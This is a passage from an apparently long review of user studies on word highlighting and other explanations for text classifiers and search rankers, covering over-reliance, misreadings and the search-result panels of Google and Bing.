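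They advise defining the question precisely and then running the model on many altered inputs. In one example, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect whether a model is sensitive to any of ten features, with a success rate above 90% and no false alarms. The calculation assumes a limit on how fast the model's output can change. The charity could settle its question with two runs, one for each word on its own.

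### What word marks cannot express

The spam filters differ in how they combine words, which highlighting words separately can't show. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even for very simple functions with correlated features, and that scoring groups of features can help. Grouping would not help the charity, though, because all three filters would give the phrase "free prize" a score of 1, which doesn't show whether removing one word is enough.

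Highlights don't show whether word order mattered. In one of the shortcuts that Bastings and colleagues planted, the order of two tokens decided the label. A perfect highlight would mark both tokens, but a reader couldn't tell from the highlight that swapping them would change the result.

Highlighting can only mark words that are present, so it cannot show that a classifier relied on the absence of words. For example, a classifier might label a review as negative because it contains no praise. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar possibility in models that select words before classifying. The selector could indicate one label by passing on no signs of any other, so readers would not find the reason among the selected words.

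A heatmap also doesn't usually show how close the score is to the point where the label changes. With the same attributions, removing "free" gets the email past the second spam filter if the filter blocks everything above 0.6, but not if it blocks everything above 0.4.

### Words that count for unobvious reasons

An accurate highlight shows that a word affected the result, but not why. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) studied words that affect a classifier's predictions in puzzling ways in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* They trained classifiers on Amazon reviews in five product categories. Each classifier had a single weight for every word, so they could see which words affected its predictions and in which direction.

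"Problems" counted as a sign of a positive review because satisfied customers write phrases like "no more problems". In reviews of car products, "fit" was a negative sign because buyers expect a part to fit and rarely mention it unless it doesn't. "Minutes" was positive for car products, where it often described a quick installation, but negative for pet products, where it tended to describe how soon something broke.

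Qu and colleagues asked 300 people to judge four words each. People without help chose the correct label half the time, the same as guessing. The researchers picked words that were likely to confuse people, so this isn't the error rate for highlighted words in general. Other groups had one or two aids: a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word, a set of example reviews, or a list of common phrases with the word. Participants also listed situations in which a reviewer might use the word to express the sentiment they had chosen.

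| Aid | More correct labels | More valid situations |
|---|---|---|
| Pie chart | Yes | No |
| Example reviews | No | Yes |
| Common phrases | Yes | Yes |
| Pie chart and example reviews | Yes | No |
| Pie chart and common phrases | Yes | Yes |

("Yes" means a statistically significant improvement over no aid.)

The pie chart practically showed people the correct label, so its success shows only that they accepted that label. Qu and colleagues warn that people who see only numbers may become convinced that a model is doing the right thing without understanding why. Common phrases helped people more because they restored the context that a single word lacks.

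People can easily think of a reason for a word's effect, whether or not it is right. In this study, a situation could count as valid if it fitted the sentiment the participant had chosen, even if that sentiment was wrong. Qu and colleagues also point out that participants in the study by Schuff and colleagues made up reasons why randomly coloured words were important. A reader who can explain a highlight may therefore still not understand the model.

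Sometimes the explanation changes the reader's own opinion. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people thought aloud while examining a model's predictions and explanations. They looked for evidence that a prediction was wrong, but sometimes revised their own ideas about which features mattered.

### Conclusions that go beyond the explanation

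*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, by Xuan, Small and colleagues, tested whether 200 people could tell what an explanation did not settle. The study used two simple models of disease risk that anyone can inspect, so the explanations were certain to be accurate. Each participant saw four explanations of one model. For each explanation, they judged two statements, one that it settled and one that it did not, as true, false or impossible to infer.

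| Explanation | Correct answers about the settled statement |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of each measurement's overall importance | 68% |
| Map of how the prediction changes with two measurements | 85% |
| A change that would have led to a low-risk prediction | 53% |
| The model itself | 50% |

People did much worse on the open statements. The explanation that described a change had the best result, 39%, and the other three scored significantly lower. The bar chart, for example, showed how much the model relied on each measurement but not in which direction. Most participants still thought they could tell from it whether a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk. They were also more confident than those who correctly answered that the chart didn't show this.

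Some participants may have answered from general knowledge, since a high body mass index increases the risk of diabetes. Each explanation also had only one open statement, so differences between explanations may partly reflect how tempting each statement was.

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), a later study, tested something closer to a heatmap. It used SHAP to show which features raised or lowered the score of one application for a higher credit limit. In interviews, four of nine people took the direction of a contribution as advice on how to change the feature. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". Bilodeau and colleagues showed that this kind of conclusion is unsafe. Seeing several kinds of explanation side by side often failed to correct such mistakes, because people used the other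 explanations to confirm what they already believed.

The researchers then showed SHAP explanations to 158 people in an online experiment. Some could first ask a chatbot questions, but nobody could use it during the test.

| Help before the test | Correct on questions the explanation answers | Correct on questions it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A short note on what the explanation shows | 67.6% | 28.7% |
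| A chatbot that also says what it can't show | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| A chatbot that also offers a more suitable explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% |

People who had used the chatbot also improved on the questions that could be answered from the explanation, so they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" more often. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, however, because they spent over five minutes longer on the study. Neither study used coloured text, but the low score with the short note suggests that a caption explaining the colours would not be enough.

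### The purpose readers see in a highlight

Someone who finds yellow marks in a used textbook will probably wonder why the previous owner made them. Schuff and colleagues cite Marzouk's list of reasons people mark text, and the marks mean something different depending on whether the reader wanted to remember something, prepare a summary, or note a contradiction, for example.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people read a program's highlights as if somebody had chosen the words for a purpose. They draw on social science research that divides explaining behaviour into describing its causes and attributing an intention. "She drank the water because she was thirsty" attributes an intention. People do this readily. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, participants saw emotions and intentions in moving geometric shapes.

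Faithfulness concerns only the causes of a decision. A highlight can correctly show which words a predictor received and still mislead readers who assume the words were chosen to summarise the text or support a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want explanations to match the purpose readers will assume, as well as the causes. Models that select words before classifying can't guarantee this, because the selection step may already have determined the class without the highlight showing this, as happened with the film review about Iran. The correct purpose is even harder to identify for heatmaps such as those of LIME and SHAP, because the model doesn't use the heatmap to reach its decision.

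Jacovi and Goldberg argue that making highlights look more natural would not solve the problem. They say a program designed to convince people has a different goal from people who want to understand it, and that this conflict is worst when the program is wrong. Their argument rests mainly on research about how people explain human behaviour, and they did not measure how often readers of highlights assume a purpose. But it fits the comment from Schuff and colleagues' participant who couldn't see why a full stop should matter to a program.

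### Highlights as a starting point for tests

One defence of highlights is that they don't have to answer the reader's question if they suggest what to test. Jacovi and Goldberg propose a procedure for doing this:

1. The model classifies the full text.
2. The user chooses another label and marks the words that seem to support it.
3. The program runs the model on those words alone. If the model doesn't give the user's label, it doesn't treat the words as sufficient evidence for it.
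4. If the model does give that label, the program looks for the fewest extra words that bring back the original one.

In their automatic version, the program chooses the words. They show it on a news story about a fault in Siemens mobile phones, which the model labelled science and technology instead of business. Without the headline, the model labelled it correctly. Adding back any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" was enough to bring back the wrong label. A heatmap might have coloured the same words, but it couldn't have shown that each was sufficient on its own.

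This approach works only if the user can run the model on edited texts. Developers usually can, but searchers can't edit other people's pages and rerun the ranking. Someone whose post a moderation system has removed may not have access to the classifier. The approach also needs a model trained on incomplete texts, as Jacovi and Goldberg's was.

In the third spam filter, removing either word alone changes nothing, so the user must also test combinations. Highlighting leaves fewer combinations to test, since three highlighted words have only eight subsets. But if an important word isn't highlighted, testing only the highlighted words won't reveal it.

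## Whether highlights help people classify text and catch model errors

Moderators and screeners seldom have time to test a model on edited texts. They read the highlighted text and decide. Highlights can make these decisions faster or more accurate, and they can help people notice when a model is wrong, but highlights that do one of these may not do the others. Someone who accepts every label from a good classifier works quickly and is usually right, but catches none of its errors.

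Many of the controlled experiments used models much weaker than today's, so their results are better evidence of how readers respond to highlights than of how current systems perform.

### Faster decisions

*An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (2025) reports the largest time saving, but its pilot had only three reviewers. They used a program that highlights the passages of a research paper relevant to each inclusion rule and adds a language model's reasons. Average review time fell from 20 minutes per article to under one minute. We can't tell from the pilot how much of the saving came from the highlights and how much from the written reasons.

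*Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019) tested highlights alone and controlled their quality. Online workers answered one of three questions about a series of texts: whether a research abstract described a study of people over 60 (135 abstracts), whether it involved technology for online social interaction (150 abstracts), or whether an Amazon review was about a book (400 reviews).

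Other workers had already marked 2,722 highlights in these texts. Two researchers graded each highlight as good, suboptimal, neutral or bad, where "bad" meant it could lead someone to the wrong answer. They counted good and suboptimal highlights as useful. Some participants saw plain text, while others saw useful highlights on none, 33%, 66% or all of their texts. Another group saw all the highlights for a text combined, with stronger colour on words that more people had marked. In total, 1,337 workers made 14,085 judgments.

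| Question | Median time, plain text | Shortest median time with highlights | Median accuracy, plain text | Median accuracy, all highlights useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People over 60? | 12.8 s | 12.4 s (combined highlights) | 67% | 78% |
| Social technology? | 32.5 s | 18.5 s (no useful highlights) | 67% | 67% |
| About a book? | 15.6 s | 9.5 s (all useful) | 94% | 94% |

On the second and third questions, workers who saw only useful highlights were significantly faster than those who saw plain text. But the fastest group on the technology question saw only unhelpful highlights. Ramírez and colleagues suspect that these workers soon learned to ignore the highlights and read the rest of the text. People whose highlights were useful a third of the time were slower, perhaps because they could neither rely on the highlights nor ignore them.

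In a second experiment, 255 workers answered the technology question about long abstracts, with useful highlights on 83% of them. When each page held six abstracts instead of three, highlights cut the median decision time by 44%, from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds. When the task had twice as many pages, they cut it by 34%. Median accuracy was 67% with and without highlights.

Highlights also made people more willing to do the work. Of the workers who opened the version with longer pages, 41% took on the task when it had highlights and only 23% when it didn't. This complicates the accuracy comparison, because the workers who took on the task without highlights may have been more committed.

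Highlights can also save people time when they have a model's suggestion to consider. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, gave 480 people comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Participants guessed what share of another group of readers had called each comment toxic, choosing from four ranges that went from "under a quarter" to "over three quarters". They took 10.2 seconds per comment without help, 11.9 seconds when they saw a model's prediction, and 10.0 seconds when they saw both the prediction and red highlights.

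### Accuracy without the model's answer

Useful highlights did not significantly improve accuracy over plain text on any of Ramírez and colleagues' three questions. Even the rise from 67% to 78% in the table could be due to chance. But poor highlights reduced accuracy on the easy question about books, where workers whose highlights were useful only a third of the time were significantly less accurate than every other group, including the one with plain text.

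A third experiment, with 1,035 workers and 8,129 judgments, used machine-generated highlights. Two programs highlighted sentences that summarised the text, and a version of BERT highlighted a passage that might answer the question.

| Program | Useful highlights, people over 60 | Useful highlights, social technology | Useful highlights, books |
|---|---|---|---|
| BertSum (summaries) | 38% | 43% | 56% |
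| Refresh (summaries) | 24% | 18% | 62% |
| Bert-QA (answers) | 49% | 40% | 59% |

None of the programs' highlights raised accuracy significantly. F1 calculated over all the judgments in a group was lower with each program's highlights than with plain text on all three questions. Newer programs would probably choose better passages, but poor highlights would still be a risk whenever they failed.

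Bert-QA also looked for supporting evidence even when there was none, a fault that better language skills alone might not fix. For a paper that had nothing to do with social technology, it could still highlight a phrase that seemed relevant. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that in such cases the program should highlight evidence against the label or highlight nothing.

A lack of highlights can also mislead people. The highlights in Carton and colleagues' experiment came from a select-then-predict model that usually marked little or nothing in comments it considered harmless. Among people who saw highlights but no prediction, 35.3% of guesses put a comment's toxicity too low, compared with 27.6% among people who saw plain text. Guesses that were too high made up 13.3%, compared with 17.9% for plain text. (The paper calls these figures false negative and false positive rates, but they are shares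 of all guesses and add up to the overall error rate.) Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Carton and colleagues think readers focused on the red words and overlooked toxic passages the model hadn't marked. A moderation team using these highlights might wrongly remove fewer posts but miss more abuse. When people also saw a prediction, highlights from a much simpler program that marked toxic keywords regardless of context worked about as well as the full model's.

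Even exact attributions can mean little to readers. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. Their classifier had one weight per word, so the highlighted words and their shades came directly from the model. With plain text, people were right 51.1% of the time, no better than guessing. Heatmaps without the classifier's label produced a small but significant improvement.

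Even that gain may have come from the three training examples that participants saw first. One participant noticed many highlighted uses of "my" and "I" in a fake review and looked for the same pattern in other reviews. The heatmap coloured important words blue whichever label they supported, so without an example, participants could not tell whether "my" suggested a fake review or a genuine one.

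### Accuracy with the model's answer

The picture changes when people see the model's label, because they can then improve simply by copying it. For a task with two labels, let *a* be the share of texts that the model labels correctly. Let *c* be the share of its correct labels that people accept, and *w* the share of its wrong labels that they accept. People's accuracy is then

$$\text{accuracy}=a\,c+(1-a)(1-w)$$

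If a highlight only makes the model more persuasive, people accept more of its correct labels (*c* rises) and more of its wrong ones (*w* rises). When the model is right 87% of the time, raising both rates by ten percentage points adds 7.4 points to people's accuracy, even though they are no better at telling correct labels from wrong ones. When the model is right half the time, the same increase does not change their accuracy.

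To test whether explanations inform people or only persuade them, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2020) chose texts on which the model was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge beer or book reviews, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The review tasks had 50 texts each and used LIME highlights. Workers earned extra bonuses for accuracy above 90%, which they couldn't reach by copying a model that was right 84% of the time.

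| Task | People alone | Model alone | People with the model's answer | People with the answer and highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (Lai and Tan) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 61.9% | 72.5% |
| Toxic comments, four options (Carton and colleagues) | 54.4% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 52.4% |
| Beer reviews (Bansal and colleagues) | 82% | 84% | 89% | 88% |

Highlights raised accuracy substantially only for the hotel reviews, where the model was far better than people. Participants would have scored even higher on those reviews by accepting every label the model gave. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern in all the earlier studies they reviewed, where explanations improved people's decisions but the model would have done better on its own.

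Lai and Tan's figures suggest that persuasion accounted for most of the gain. People who saw the label and the heatmap accepted 78.7% of the classifier's labels and were 72.5% accurate. By the formula, they accepted about 79% of its correct labels and 74% of its wrong ones. Someone who accepted 78.7% of the labels at random would have been 71.2% accurate.

Lai and Tan also showed some participants heatmaps that coloured random words. These participants accepted 73.4% of the labels, significantly more than those who saw no heatmap. Real heatmaps were more persuasive than random ones, so the choice of words mattered, but some of the effect came from the colouring itself.

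A sentence about the classifier's accuracy worked at least as well as a heatmap. When people saw the label and read that the classifier was about 87% accurate, their own accuracy reached 74.6%. But people also accepted more labels when the sentence falsely gave the accuracy as 50%, which would make the labels worthless. Adding that the classifier was "correct 5 out of 10 times" largely removed this effect.

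In the experiment on toxic comments, Carton and colleagues selected comments on which the model should have been right half the time. Its accuracy was only 37.5% against the new readers' ratings, so copying it could not help participants. They knew that the model was unreliable, but still agreed with 53.5% of its predictions when they could see them, compared with 43.2% when they couldn't. Highlights left overall agreement almost unchanged. They tended to make people more sceptical of predictions that a comment was toxic, where there were marked words to examine, and less sceptical of predictions that it was harmless.

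The effect of highlights also depends on what else people see. In Bansal and colleagues' study, everyone who saw the model's answer also saw its confidence, as a percentage adjusted to match how often the model was right. Lai and Tan's participants saw no such number unless they were in a group that read about the classifier's accuracy. Part of the highlights' effect in their study may therefore have been reassurance that a single number can also provide.

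### Catching the model's errors

Highlights can leave people's average accuracy unchanged while helping on some texts and hurting on others. For the beer reviews, highlights that supported the model's label made people more accurate when the label was right and less accurate when it was wrong. With a model that is right 84% of the time, a gain of one percentage point in people's accuracy where the model is right cancels a loss of about five points where it is wrong.

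Bansal and colleagues tried to reduce this over-reliance by also highlighting words that supported the opposite label in a second colour. In one version, the second colour appeared only when the model's confidence was below a threshold. People then agreed with the model less often on those texts, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting a label helps only if the person then classifies the text correctly without it.

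One of the researchers also picked a short, convincing phrase for each label by hand, but people did no better with these phrases than with LIME's words. This result is compatible with the harm that Ramírez and colleagues found from poor highlights, because even a well-chosen phrase makes an error harder to notice when it supports the wrong label.

The book reviews were an exception. When the model misclassified them, people did about 5% better if they saw highlights supporting its label than if they saw only its confidence. People working alone correctly classified most of the book reviews that the model got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the model make obvious errors and learned to rely on it less. The participants received feedback after every review, which moderators and screeners usually don't.

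People can also prefer highlights that don't help them. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) had 136 people judge whether answers to questions about short passages were correct. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong. Some groups saw heatmaps from integrated gradients or from a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, and one saw words that other people had highlighted. Other groups saw only the answer marked in the passage, a written explanation, or no explanation. The researchers told everyone that an AI system had produced all the answers and explanations.

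| What participants saw | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 81% |
| No highlights | 79% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 73% |
| Human highlights | 72% |
| Only the answer marked | 72% |

(The table leaves out the groups with written explanations, who judged a different set of questions.)

The differences in the table are not statistically significant, and Pafla and colleagues say the study was too small to detect small effects. But participants rated the human highlights as significantly more helpful than either kind of machine heatmap, and the average difference from integrated gradients was 1.2 points out of 5. The human highlights were not rated significantly more helpful than marking the answer alone.

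Across all the groups, people recognised 95% of the correct answers but only 52% of the wrong ones. Those who trusted the AI system more tended to do worse (correlation −0.38), as did those who found its explanations more helpful (−0.26). Pafla and colleagues infer that an explanation that seems helpful can worsen performance when it supports a wrong answer.

Bansal and colleagues' results make the inference plausible, but the correlations don't establish it. Half the answers were wrong, so a suspicious person would do better than a trusting one whatever the explanation looked like. While preparing the study, the researchers noticed that they favoured heatmaps marking the words they would have chosen. They advise designers not to call heatmaps explanations.

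*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested several ways of showing how unsure a language model was. Showing uncertainty for individual tokens made people agree with the model more often, without making them better at detecting its errors. These marks were not attributions, but the result suggests that people can take detailed information about a model as a reason to trust it, even when that information is about the model's uncertainty.

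### Predicting the model's behaviour

Highlights might still help people indirectly, by teaching them how a model behaves so that they can anticipate its errors on new texts. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 students who had taken courses in computer science or statistics. The study used two kinds of test:

- **New texts:** students studied 16 examples with the model's labels and then predicted its labels for other texts. They returned to the same examples, now with explanations, and made the same predictions again.
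- **Edited texts:** students saw a text and the model's label and predicted the label for an edited version. They then repeated the task with an explanation of the original label.

Students saw no explanations for the texts they were asked about, since those could have revealed the answer. Half of the model's labels were wrong, so students could not predict them just by working out the true label. The study collected 2,166 responses, some about film reviews and some about a table of personal data that a model used to predict income.

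| Type of data | Average accuracy without explanations | Change with LIME | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 62.7% | +1.0 points | −8.6 to +10.6 |
| Personal data | 70.7% | +11.3 points | +2.4 to +20.1 |

LIME clearly helped with the personal data. The study found no clear benefit for text, but the interval is wide enough to include a substantial gain or loss. The students saw LIME's five chosen words with their numerical weights instead of a heatmap, which gave them more exact information than colours provide.

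Word scores can fail to show that changing a few words would reverse a model's label. In one study, a model labelled the film review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Students had to predict the label if "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid". The new label was negative. LIME had given each of its five words a weight below 0.04, while the starting value of its formula was 0.91, so its explanation gave no sign that these changes would reverse the label. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct after students had seen the study's various explanations.

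In Hase and Bansal's study, students gave LIME the highest average rating for text, 4.8 out of 7, when asked whether an explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". But the study found no evidence that an explanation's rating predicted whether the student's answer was correct. Favourable surveys are therefore weak evidence that highlights improve decisions. For example, Vitale and colleagues report that 37 software professionals found FeatureSHAP's scores useful for judging a language model's output, but the survey did not measure whether they caught more errors.

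Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants in prediction tests. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can succeed at these tests without using the explanations, so its success doesn't show that a person would learn anything from them.

A more direct approach is to tell people where a model tends to fail. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) looked for types of question that a large language model often got wrong and taught these patterns to users. The lessons helped people anticipate errors but did not improve the combined accuracy of person and model.

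### Adding reasons and evidence

Carton and colleagues suspect that highlights didn't help people classify toxic comments more accurately because people could easily find the offensive words but had trouble predicting how other readers would take them. In Naveed and colleagues' study of fake product reviews, the vast majority of participants viewed word highlighting negatively. A few valued it for quick reading, and several suggested combining a written explanation with a small number of highlights.

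A surgeon in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* had a similar complaint about heatmaps over images of anatomy, that they show where the system is looking but not how confident it is. These heatmaps received the lowest average score of the techniques tested.

Written explanations can supply information that highlights leave out. In *BiasX* (2023), Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues gave people short statements of the social bias that a post implied. As with highlights, the benefit depended heavily on their quality. On toxic posts that were hard to recognise, performance rose by 7.2% with expert-written statements and by 2.4% with model-generated ones.

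*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several kinds of help for people answering LSAT questions with a model that was right 60% of the time. People who saw explanations from a language model accepted 89.2% of the correct answers and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones, the highest rates of any group. They were also the only group to score above the model's 60%.

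Fluent explanations can also make errors more convincing. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) had people check AI-generated answers against a source document. With a language model's explanations, people worked fast but trusted the answers too much, which lowered their accuracy. With passages retrieved from the document, they worked faster than with the full text and did about as well.

Access to evidence may also protect people from bad explanations. Sun describes a fact-checking experiment in which Warren and co-workers made the evidence documents available beside the model's answer. Written explanations did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation, and participants' comments suggest that they often used the documents to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

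## What searchers learn from explanations of their results

Moderators and screeners have to label every text, so researchers can count their mistakes. Searchers mostly decide which page to open, and studies of search explanations tend to measure how well informed people feel or how quickly they choose a page. Neither measure shows whether people understand the ranker. Someone who understood it could predict, for instance, which page would rise if they dropped a word from the query.

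### The panels at Google and Bing

Next to most Google results is a small menu icon that opens a panel called "About this result". Kearns (2021), in *A quick way to learn more about your search results*, introduced it as a way to find out where information comes from. Later that year, Tucker (2021), in *Learn more*, announced that the panel would also show how a result relates to the query. The help page on which Google describes this part of the panel lists the statements that may appear there, including these:

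| Statement in the panel | Could marked words in the snippet show this? |
|---|---|
| "These search terms appear in this result" | Yes |
| "Terms related to your search appear in this result" | Yes, if the engine also marks related words |
| "Other websites with your search terms link to this result" | No |
| "This result is relevant for searches near …" | No |
| "This result was published recently" | No |

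The statement about links can explain results that highlighting matched words can't. A search for "the google blog" finds a site called the Keyword because other sites use that phrase when they link to it, whether or not the page contains those words.

The panel doesn't show how much each factor counted. For the nursery's page about saxifrages, it could show that both search words appear, but not that one of them accounted for most of the score. It doesn't compare results either, so the first and ninth pages may have identical panels. Google also warns that a statement in the panel can seem wrong, for example because the page has changed since Google last visited it.

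The panel's search tips let people test an explanation. Someone who searches for "best jogging shoes" and gets pages about running shoes can put "jogging" in quotation marks. If the results change, the engine had probably been accepting related words.

Google's help pages still describe the panel, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Swaps Three Dots With Question Mark For About This Site* (2025) reports a test of a new icon for it. In some regions, the panel also leads to a longer description of the source. According to Google's *Learn more about a web page*, this can include how the site describes itself and what other sites write about it.

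Bing's equivalent, Page insights, summarizes the page instead of explaining its ranking. Microsoft (2021) introduced it for desktop computers. The summary opens when the searcher hovers over a lightbulb icon, and it includes a button that jumps to the relevant part of the page. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Search Page Insights Expandable Sections* (2023) reports changes to the feature's layout.

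Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* lists the main ranking factors in rough order of importance: relevance, quality and credibility, user engagement, freshness, location and language, and loading time. Their relative importance can vary from search to search, so the list can't explain why a particular page came first.

### What searchers say they want

Juneja and colleagues interviewed 12 people in September 2022 for *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations*. All lived in the United States, used search engines daily and had no technical background. None knew about the extra information that Google and Bing offered beside each result.

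The interviewer first asked searchers what would help them choose between results, without mentioning explanations. They wanted previews, longer descriptions, pictures and signs of credibility, but nobody brought up explanations. They had questioned results in the past when something looked wrong, such as an irrelevant page or an unfamiliar site, and some had wondered about the order of the results.

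Once the 12 searchers knew what an explanation might contain, their interest in having one depended on what they were searching for. Ten saw no use for an explanation when the question had a single clear answer, but nine thought one would be very helpful for learning about a whole topic. They also wanted explanations more when a lot depended on the answer, as in medical searches, or when they would have to visit a place or use a product.

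Many of the 12 participants found the statements in Google's panel too broad or too obvious. One said that knowing a result suited a region as large as the United States did not help much. All 12 liked Bing's page previews, and most liked Google's option to remove a result and send feedback.

Much of what participants wanted was evidence about the page. One hoped that a high rank would be due to something like peer review, which a ranker may not have used. A list of matching words can't provide that reassurance, and the health-snippet study showed that a snippet can match the query and still misrepresent its page.

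The interviews had only 12 participants, so they can't show how common these views are. The participants also described benefits they imagined, and two never understood what an explanation of search results was, even after seeing examples.

Other research has found gaps in what people know about ranking. *Explaining Documents' Relevance to Search Queries* (Rahimi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) cites a study by Thomas and co-workers that asked searchers why an engine had chosen each result. Engines vary their results to cover different meanings of a query, but fewer than 1% of searchers mentioned this. According to Juneja and colleagues, the same study found that searchers wrongly believed sites could pay for a higher place among the ordinary results, which Microsoft rules out for Bing. A panel that lists matching words would not correct either misunderstanding.

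### A sentence beside the highlight

Schott and colleagues built a laptop assistant that asks about purpose, price, screen size, storage, memory and battery life, narrows a set of 3,638 laptops after each answer, and recommends one. In their study, 47 people saw the recommendation without an explanation, 43 saw it with the relevant attributes highlighted, and 45 saw the highlights with explanatory sentences beside them, such as "So I searched for: 15 inches or less."

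Participants answered each question on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the averages.

| Question | No explanation | Highlights | Highlights and sentences | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the assistant explain why it recommended the laptop? | 3.04 | 3.26 | 3.96 | Sentences beat both other groups |
| Did it give information about how it considered my preferences? | 3.30 | 3.42 | 4.13 | Sentences beat both other groups |
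| How easy was it to understand the reason? | 3.96 | 4.00 | 4.38 | Sentences beat no explanation |
| Did I understand the reason? | 4.00 | 4.09 | 4.29 | None |
| How confident am I in my decision? | 3.79 | 4.02 | 4.00 | None |
| How likely am I to buy the laptop? | 3.19 | 3.23 | 3.36 | None |
| Did the assistant help me find a suitable product? | 3.70 | 3.60 | 3.89 | None |

Highlights alone made no significant difference to any of these ratings. When asked what other explanations they would like, 26% of the people who saw only highlights wanted to know why the assistant had chosen that laptop, compared with 23% of those who saw no explanation.

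The sentences had their largest effects on the first two questions, about whether the assistant had provided an explanation. People who had just read several sentences beginning "So I searched for" had good reason to agree that it had. The sentences did not significantly raise people's belief that they understood the recommendation, which was already high without any explanation. The study didn't test whether people did understand it, for example by asking them which laptops the assistant would have ruled out.

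No participant saw the sentences without the highlights, so the study can't show whether the highlights contributed anything. Participants' comments suggest they contributed little. In the group that saw both, 64% said the explanations helped them understand the recommendation, and 9% said the highlights did.

Of the people who saw the sentences, 15% found them obvious, a complaint similar to the one about Google's panel. These participants had mostly given the assistant exact figures, so there was little interpretation to explain. Schott and colleagues suggest that showing the sentences only when a request is vague may be enough. They also think other factors limited participants' confidence, including brand preferences and not having a second laptop to compare.

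### A few words about each page

Rahimi and colleagues wanted explanations that went beyond matching words. Their program, GenEx, describes in a few words which aspect of the query a page covers. For one page found with the query "Obamacare", a good explanation would be "impacts on medicare tax".

One study compared search results that had only snippets with results that had both snippets and short explanations, using material the researchers had prepared by hand. Each query was the title of a Wikipedia article, and the five results were sections from that article. Participants read a description of what a searcher wanted to know and had to choose the one section that covered it. Fifty-one online workers made 1,440 judgments, half with the explanations and half without.

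| What participants saw | Correct choices | Average time for correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets | 66% | 35.7 s |
| Snippets and short explanations | 91% | 23.1 s |

The time fell by 35%. (The paper's text also gives times of 32.4 and 25.4 seconds, a reduction of 22%.)

These are large improvements, but the conditions were favourable. People were looking for one section of an article, which a short label can identify easily, and they didn't have to deal with a program's mistakes. The explanations helped participants choose better by telling them more about the pages. They couldn't have taught participants anything about ranking, because Rahimi and colleagues had put the results in random order.

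In a later test of explanations generated by GenEx itself, a majority of raters preferred them to those of the strongest competing program in 73% of cases. The test measured the quality of the wording, not whether people found pages faster.

Rahimi and colleagues also tried using word attributions as descriptions. They scored descriptions from 0 to 1 by how much their words overlapped with the original section headings. The words LIME rated most important to a BERT ranker scored 0.01, compared with 0.36 for GenEx. GenEx had an advantage because it had learned from such headings, but the result still shows that words that affect a ranker's score can be useless as a description of the page.

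### The weights of the query words

Chios and Verberne (2020), in *Helping results assessment by adding explainable elements*, tried to explain the ranker itself. Their neural ranker gives each query word a weight and multiplies it by how well the word matches the document:

$$s(q,d)=\sum_i g_i\,m_i(d),\qquad g_i=\frac{e^{w\cdot x_i}}{\sum_j e^{w\cdot x_j}}$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the vector of query word *i*, *w* is a list of numbers learned in training, and *m*ᵢ(*d*) is the word's match with document *d*. The weights *g*ᵢ add up to 1, so Chios and Verberne displayed them as a doughnut chart next to the results. For the query "Nobel prize winners", "Nobel" had the largest slice.

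The chart shows numbers the ranker really uses, but the weights depend only on the query. Every document in the list has the same chart, so it can't explain why one ranks above another. The word with the largest slice may not even be the one that contributed most to a document's score, as in this invented example:

| Query word | Weight in the chart | Match with the document | Contribution to the score |
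|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobel" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| "prize" | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| "winners" | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

"Nobel" takes up half the chart but supplies only 19% of this document's score.

In the study, 22 volunteers looked at results for six queries, three in an ordinary layout and three in a layout with the chart. The chart layout also showed a thumbnail of each document with the best-matching passage highlighted. Both layouts had the same snippets with the query words in bold.

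Participants rated how well they could understand why the engine had returned the results at an average of 3.4 out of 5 with the ordinary layout and 4.2 with the additions, a significant difference. With the additions, they also felt better able to tell which results were useful, but they were not significantly better at picking the relevant documents. They found 75% of the relevant documents with the additions and 62% without, and 59% of their choices were correct with the additions and 53% without.

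With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real improvement. It also tested the chart and the pictures together, so either could have caused the higher ratings. Participants did not have to use the chart to predict a ranking, and someone could have felt well informed while wrongly believing that the largest slice explained every result.

### Labels for disputed topics

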